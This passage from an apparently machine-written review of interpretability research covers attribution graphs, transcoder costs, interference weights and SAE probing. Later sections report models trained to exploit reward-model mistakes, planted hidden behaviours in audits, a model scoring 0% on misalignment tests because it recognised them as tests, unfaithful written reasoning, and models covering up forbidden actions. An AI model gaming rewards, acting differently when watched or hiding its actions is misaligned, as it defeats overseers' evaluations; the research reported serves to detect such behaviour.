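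Low consistency does not rule out a general mechanism, though. Only 200 of the 10,000 sums, or 2%, combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. A feature for adding 6 and 9 could never appear in half of the examples, however important it is when active. If Haiku adds last digits with a table, the table generalises as a whole, but a threshold applied to each feature separately would discard every entry.

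### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

Researchers have also tried to read general circuits directly from a transcoder's virtual weights. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from one feature to a later one is

(sum of the first feature's decoder directions at the layers in between) · (the later feature's encoder direction)

It covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token position. Routes through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend.

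The difficulty is that interference can produce a large virtual weight between unrelated features. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and a feature for French text writes (1, 0). A feature that predicts French words reads (0.5, 0.87), which gives a virtual weight of 0.5. A feature for chess openings has to fit into the same two dimensions and reads (0.8, 0.6), so its virtual weight is 0.8. When the French feature is active at 2, it adds 1.6 to the chess feature's input. If the chess feature has a threshold of 3 and nothing else in the text is about chess, it stays off, and the larger of the two connections has no effect.

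*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that superposition makes interference weights, connections with no useful function, unavoidable, and that avoiding them was Anthropic's main reason for turning to graphs of single prompts. The paper describes small networks trained to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections matched across two networks trained from different random seeds, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic version, useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

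Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by taking into account how often features are active together. If V is the virtual weight, s the source feature's activation and t the target's, they calculate

V × (average of s × t) / (average of t)

over many tokens. They call this target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activation. The table adds a third target to the French example, a feature that predicts English words.

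| Target | Virtual weight | Average French activation while the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| French words | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Chess openings | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| English words | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA rightly removes the chess connection, but it also removes the connection to English words, which may be useful. If the French feature switches the English one off, the connection itself keeps the two from being active together. An attribution graph for a French passage would also miss this connection, because the graph includes only active features.

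In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking connections by TWERA gave far more sensible results. However, many connections with tiny virtual weights also ranked highly, so the ranking partly reflects which features tend to be active together rather than how strongly they are connected. For addition, the researchers found readable connections without TWERA by considering only features active on sums.

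### Interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured what interference weights do in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out the roughly 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs.

They gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

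½ × average over tokens of Var(a)

Here a is the weight's contribution to each logit, and the variance counts each possible next token in proportion to its probability. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3. Their scores are about 0.0002 and 0.105, so the second weight has about 500 times the effect, even though it adds less to the logit.

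The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN", and ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place.

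Inhibition also matters for a feature that is active on line breaks in repetitive code. The feature gets similar input through attention on other whitespace, but strong negative weights from those tokens keep it off. Someone looking only at the positive connections would find mostly token positions, whose effects largely cancel out.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of a random sample of weights had a positive average effect, so a better way of detecting interference would not shorten the list of weights much. However, the researchers estimate that about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, account for 90% of total helpfulness. They suspect that a sparse description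 would need different units, such as groups of tokens by language or part of speech.

Global weights can still help with the narrower question of which prompts a given feature matters on. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to "green" and promote similar tokens. When the model is asked the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. TWERA connects the first to features for naming colours and the second to features for colour codes in software. Consistent with this, inhibiting the second changes the answer when the model is asked for green's colour code.

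The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the right feature's average rank was 0.457 when the model read only example passages. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved this to 0.446, and adding each feature's strongest TWERA connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, it was 0.355. In this small test, downstream connections provided some information that the usual descriptions lack, but far from enough to predict which feature will matter.

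### Merging graphs from many prompts

Lindsey and colleagues suggested in 2025 that future methods could automatically merge graphs from different prompts. A transcoder has the same features on every prompt, so the nodes are easy to match, and the simplest method is to average each feature's influence across the graphs. Anthropic researchers did this for refusals, using graphs for 200 harmful requests. Several dozen features were consistently influential and strongly connected to one another. Features for particular dangers tended to activate more general ones for harmful requests.

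Averaging works less well when a general mechanism uses different features on different prompts. Suppose the feature for 6 and 9 has an influence of 0.30 on the 2% of sums that need it, and a feature for "this is a maths problem" has an influence of 0.05 on every sum. Their averages are 0.006 and 0.05, so the merged graph ranks the less informative feature first. Grouping features by their role before averaging would avoid this. ADAG takes a step toward this by clustering neurons based on their causes and effects over many prompts. Researchers could also group the prompts first, because GPT-2's IOI circuits fall into distinct clusters.

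*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a computational graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, then compares the graphs, without merging them, for structural differences between correct and faulty steps. This can reveal a pattern that recurs across prompts, but it doesn't show the underlying circuits directly.

### Evidence that a mechanism is general

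To show that a mechanism is general, researchers would have to state its range, such as all sums of two numbers below 100, and then predict the effects of interventions on prompts they had not used to find it, including some that look quite different. The addition circuit has passed one test of this kind. Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations, just before the year of publication. In one, the journal's volume number is 36 and its first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Anthropic researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the table implies. This is much stronger evidence than a correct prediction about another sum in the same format, although it tests only a few entries of the table.

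Testing a mechanism outside its stated range shows where it stops working. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that accuracy at addition still collapsed as numbers got longer, even when models had better internal representations of last digits. The models may have failed to represent long numbers rather than to add them, and the experiment could not fully separate the two. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number representations appear in many kinds of language model, but that models sharing them can differ in what they can do with them, so finding the same representation in another model does not show that the mechanism holds there too.

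A similar test could help decide between the table and the rotation. Researchers could find the neurons that matter most for adding 6 and 9, ablate them, and run all 10,000 sums. If those neurons store one entry of a table, most of the new errors should be among the 200 sums that add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. If they help to rotate a circle, sums of numbers with other last digits should go wrong as well.

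## Coverage, cost and practical use in large models

Researchers have tested circuits mostly on short prompts, often in small models, and have often chosen prompts that suit the methods. In a large model, the circuits also have to account for most of what the model does (coverage). Finding them has to take few enough resources that people will repeat the work for each new model (cost), and investigators have to learn something from them that they could not learn with less resource-intensive methods (use). So far, coverage is poor, the cost is manageable only up to medium-sized models, and there is little evidence of practical use.

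### What the graphs leave out

Coverage can mean the share of prompts that produce an informative graph, or the share of the computation that each graph explains. Lindsey and colleagues got informative graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The share of computation explained varies from graph to graph and can be close to zero. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the graph for an obfuscated malware request consists almost entirely of error nodes, so it doesn't show what in the model leads to the response. A dictionary learns from ordinary text, so it probably does worst on strange inputs, which people often write when they want a model to misbehave.

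Average scores can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Researchers often report the share of a model's performance that remains when they replace an activation with its reconstruction, with zero ablation counting as 0%. Suppose that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 5, while the reconstruction raises it by 0.1. The SAE then recovers 98% of the performance. But if lowering the loss by 0.1 takes ten times as much training compute, the model with the reconstruction performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

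*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a single SAE usually did at least this much damage, and that the resulting model might perform only as well as one with less than a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed in a reply that the usual scale gives misleadingly large numbers. Dictionaries have improved since then, but in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team still saw no sign that the error would go away (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

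Even a perfect dictionary would leave gaps, because an attribution graph contains only active features, and a model may give an answer because some other feature is off. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that are on by default when a user asks a question and lead it to say it cannot answer. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names switch these default features off, and Haiku answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not know, the default features stay on and Haiku declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku claimed that he plays chess.

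Suppose one of the "can't answer" features gets an input of 3 from the question format and −4 from the Jordan features. Its total input is −1, so it is off and the graph shows neither contribution, even though Haiku would have declined to answer without the −4. Comparing the two names reveals the missing feature, but someone has to think of the comparison. Otherwise they would have to search millions of inactive features for those that would have changed the answer if active.

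Freezing attention also hides some influences. In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has almost no effect on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend.

Finally, each graph covers one token, so a 1,000-token reply has 1,000 graphs. A language model could annotate them all for $600 at the highest price mentioned earlier, 60 cents per graph, but nobody has shown how to combine them into one account of the reply. Nanda and colleagues point out that current models also hold long conversations and use software tools, and that most interpretability techniques struggle with such behaviour.

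### What dictionaries cost

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama-3.2-1B took 136 GPU-hours, which most university groups could afford. CLTs for larger models are harder to afford because each feature needs a decoder direction for every layer it writes to, so a CLT grows faster than the model it is trained on.

Let the model have L layers and a residual stream of d dimensions, and let the dictionary have k features per dimension in each layer. Counting encoder and decoder directions, the total numbers of parameters are about

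per-layer transcoders: 2kd²L

cross-layer transcoder: kd²L(L + 3) / 2

Draye and colleagues used 65,536 features per layer for a model with 2,048 dimensions, so k, the number of features per dimension, is 32. The second column of the table uses the same k for a model shaped like Llama-70B.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 80 |
| Dimensions | 2,048 | 8,192 |
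| Parameters in per-layer transcoders | 4.3 billion | 340 billion |
| Parameters in a CLT | 20 billion | 7.1 trillion |
| Stored activations for 300 million tokens | 20 TB | 400 TB |

The per-layer transcoders would be about five times the size of the larger model, and the CLT about 100 times. The larger CLT would have 21 million features, fewer than the 30 million in Haiku's, so the example is not unrealistically large. A developer could use fewer features, but this would leave more of the model's computation in the error nodes. Letting each feature write to only a few later layers would also make the CLT smaller, though the graphs would lose some of the simplicity that CLTs provide.

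Draye and colleagues save some compute by looking up only the decoder directions of active features. This helps early in training, because each token had fewer than 100 active features within the first third. It does not reduce the memory used by the parameters. Their compression of the stored activations is also lossy, with an error of 12.5%.

According to Machine Herald (2026), Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, provides dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, 5,500 times the uncompressed size of the Llama run's data, and trained more than a trillion parameters. In 2025 Goodfire released single-layer SAEs for two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A single-layer SAE shows what the model represents at that layer but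 not how the model computed it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe their work on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters as the largest study of feature circuits in open models. Anthropic's Haiku, for which graphs have also been published, may be larger, but Anthropic has not disclosed its size.

Ameisen and colleagues argue that the resources needed to train a CLT are justified because every later graph can use it. Whether they are depends on how long people keep studying the model. Researchers can study neurons without training a dictionary, though they still have to find and interpret the circuits. Cammarata says that Goodfire has examined neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

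### Features against simpler detectors

If features stand for concepts, they should make good detectors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared classifiers that use SAE features with linear probes on the model's original activations. They were most interested in kinds of request that were missing from the training data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should generalise better.

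The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent. In a circuit made of these features, that information would be in the error nodes.

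Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets, under conditions where they expected SAEs to help, such as few examples or many wrong labels. SAE classifiers sometimes beat standard ones on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard classifiers and picking the most promising one each time did not reliably improve the results. SAEs also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, until the researchers got similar results without them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers had looked hard for a strong baseline.

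These are tests of detection, in which someone already knows the concept and has labelled examples. Researchers trace circuits mainly when they do not know what they will find. Nanda and colleagues similarly consider SAEs powerful for discovering the unexpected, but recommend building a dataset once there is something specific to study.

### Audits with a planted behaviour

An audit of a deliberately altered model tests discovery more directly, because the organisers know the answer and the investigators do not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, even when this meant exploiting the reward models' known mistakes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had its weights and training data, and all three found the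 objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The successful teams also had the data, so the result does not isolate the effect of SAEs. Ordinary semantic search, which finds passages with similar meanings, was a good baseline for the SAE-based search.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools more systematically. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that use other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not make the agent more successful. The internal tools in both studies mainly read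 features or activations, so neither study shows what an attribution graph would add.

Internal methods other than dictionaries have had a clearer success in investigating a real model. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers then used a form of steering, subtracting a direction for being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

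### Planning in small and medium-sized models

Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to study whether models plan words ahead. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activates features for "rabbit" before it writes a second line that ends in that word. Changing those features altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen define a model as planning a word only if its internal representation of that word causes it both to write the word later and to choose earlier words that fit. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but this is not planning by their definition because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

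The main test, run on five Qwen-3 models, uses unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant".

| Parameters | Choice of article when "an" is right | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Improves with size | Far fewer active on failures than on successes |
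| 14 billion | "an" more than 80% of the time | Many active on both |

The researchers found the planning features automatically by selecting features that were active on "is" and either promoted the planned word or had it in at least half of their top ten examples. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where they had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong. Results for sentences that needed "a" hardly changed, which suggests that the features matter mainly when the model has to override its tendency to write "a", the more common article.

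Zeroing randomly chosen features, used as a control, occasionally did harm, but multiplying them never helped. When the researchers froze all the other features, the effects of the planning features became much weaker. The features for "accountant" therefore work largely through others that promote "a" or "an", as the graphs indicated.

The models' outputs were enough to show that larger models choose the article better. The graphs also showed that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have a weak version of the same mechanism, and that strengthening it corrects their mistakes. A probe could not have established this, because it can predict a future word from information the model never uses. Steering with contrasting prompts might have shown that "accountant" affects the article, but not the intermediate step.

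The study also limits what we can conclude from the example of Haiku planning a rhyme with "rabbit". Given 985 opening lines of couplets, the larger Qwen models completed the rhyme more than half the time. They often identified the rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom adjusted the preceding words to suit it.

### Checking written reasoning and code

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the written version may not match how they reach the answer. In principle an attribution graph could reveal the mismatch, but tracing every token of a long text is expensive. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace a small part of each sentence instead. Their method:

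1. Drops the tokens that the model was most certain of.
2. Replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model finish the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change.
3. Combines these changes with the model's uncertainty to select a few important tokens, then traces back from the last of them, with only the selected tokens as sources.
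4. Uses a neural network to turn each sentence's graph into a vector.
5. Compares this series of vectors with another made from the model's activations on the same sentences.

Shen and colleagues treat a large difference as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They report that their detector performed best among those they compared on four datasets and required less computation than full graphs.

The result is less direct than it sounds because both series come from the model's internals, although the second is supposed to represent the text. The labels used to define success are also based on visible signs of unfaithful reasoning, not on knowledge of the true computation, so the detector may be learning to recognise those signs. The natural baseline would be a probe trained on the same labels without the graphs.

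*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs to predict whether each line of code that Gemma-2-2B writes is correct. It summarises each graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how densely they are connected, and how much influence comes from error nodes compared with features. A gradient-boosted decision tree then learns which values go with mistakes. The method covers Python, Java and C++, and He and colleagues report that it consistently beats the methods they compared it with, including temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's own confidence. They also corrected some faulty code by changing features.

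Single measurements are much weaker predictors. The number of active features differs between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, using this number alone to pick the incorrect line from a pair containing one of each would work about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores are also limited because they measure agreement with labels from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Anyone who can run the code can test it directly.

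In both applications, a classifier uses the graphs and no person reads them. These applications could provide useful alarms, but an alarm does not need interpretable nodes, and an investigator would still have to find out what went wrong.

### What the research groups now prioritise

The mixed record has led researchers to different strategies. Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), comparing it to giving a programmer a debugger instead of printed messages. The benefit is greatest when several explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model that seems well behaved might be scheming. A method that only checks behaviour cannot tell these explanations apart.

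Cammarata also wants to understand whole networks, but by studying their neurons and circuits directly. He thinks the field turned to dictionaries because neurons looked hopelessly tangled, and that this was a mistake. He proposes doing ordinary science at a large scale, with AI agents running many of the experiments. This approach keeps circuits as the main object of study and avoids having to train dictionaries, but it depends on the disputed claim that most neurons are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

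Google DeepMind's team has moved away from full reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by their own and others' progress, and they list reconstruction error, superposition and self-repair among the obstacles. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, choose a measurable proxy task, and try simple methods such as prompting and probes first. They regret spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity instead of measuring what SAEs were good for.

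They do not ask others to stop ambitious reverse-engineering, which they call one bet among several. They also still see a use for circuits, since predicting the outcome of an intervention can be one of their tasks. But they think reverse-engineering should be judged like everything else, by whether it helps with a task.

Some critics object to the test itself. One commenter on the post argued that major discoveries tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that internal methods require more resources than black-box ones, so judging both by task results will favour whatever improves the scores, whether or not it produces understanding. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the outcome was foreseeable.

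Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misalignment that they do not verbalise and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

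Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what models have started to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents want to know why the model acted as it did, which they may not be able to learn from its outputs.

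These reasons concern urgency, so Anthropic's change is weaker evidence against circuits than DeepMind's, which followed disappointing results. Anthropic is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise. Finding the cause of a behaviour is an obvious use for a circuit. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues had already investigated why Haiku gives wrong answers to some multiple-choice questions that it associates with harm.

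Other tools also use techniques from circuit research. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes a new version of the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at each layer. The new version calculates those gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP. The lens can reveal an intermediate step such as "Texas" without a dictionary, but unlike a circuit, it does not show what produced that step or which later components used it.

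### Tests for a large-scale analysis

Supporters and critics of reverse-engineering could settle part of their disagreement by agreeing on tests in advance. In one such test, two groups would predict the model's outputs on new prompts, with and without a node disabled. One group would work from the circuit and the other from the model's past outputs alone. The circuit would add something only if the group using it predicted more accurately. The prompts should include unusual ones, because coverage seems weakest there.

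Tests of blind discovery should plant mechanisms as well as behaviours. Existing audits hide behaviours, which a persistent investigator may elicit with the right prompt. The organisers could also train two models to give the same answers in different ways, one by looking up each answer and the other by calculating it. Investigators who could only prompt the models on those questions would have to guess which was which, while those who could also trace the models' circuits should be able to tell.

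The analysts should also estimate how much they have missed. If the organisers plant 20 mechanisms and the analysts find 12, they have missed 40% of the planted ones, and perhaps a similar share of the rest. Another way is to have two teams work separately and compare their findings, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 mechanisms and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of what the first did, so if the teams' chances of finding a mechanism are independent, its 15 are about half of all the mechanisms, giving a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so they have missed about 5. The number missed is probably higher, because teams using the same dictionary will tend to miss the same mechanisms.

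In all of these comparisons, a team that uses prompts, probes or steering should get as much staff time and compute as the team that traces circuits, including the compute for training the dictionary. For Draye and colleagues' Llama dictionary, that adds 136 GPU-hours if the dictionary serves one investigation, and about 1.4 GPU-hours per investigation if it serves 100.
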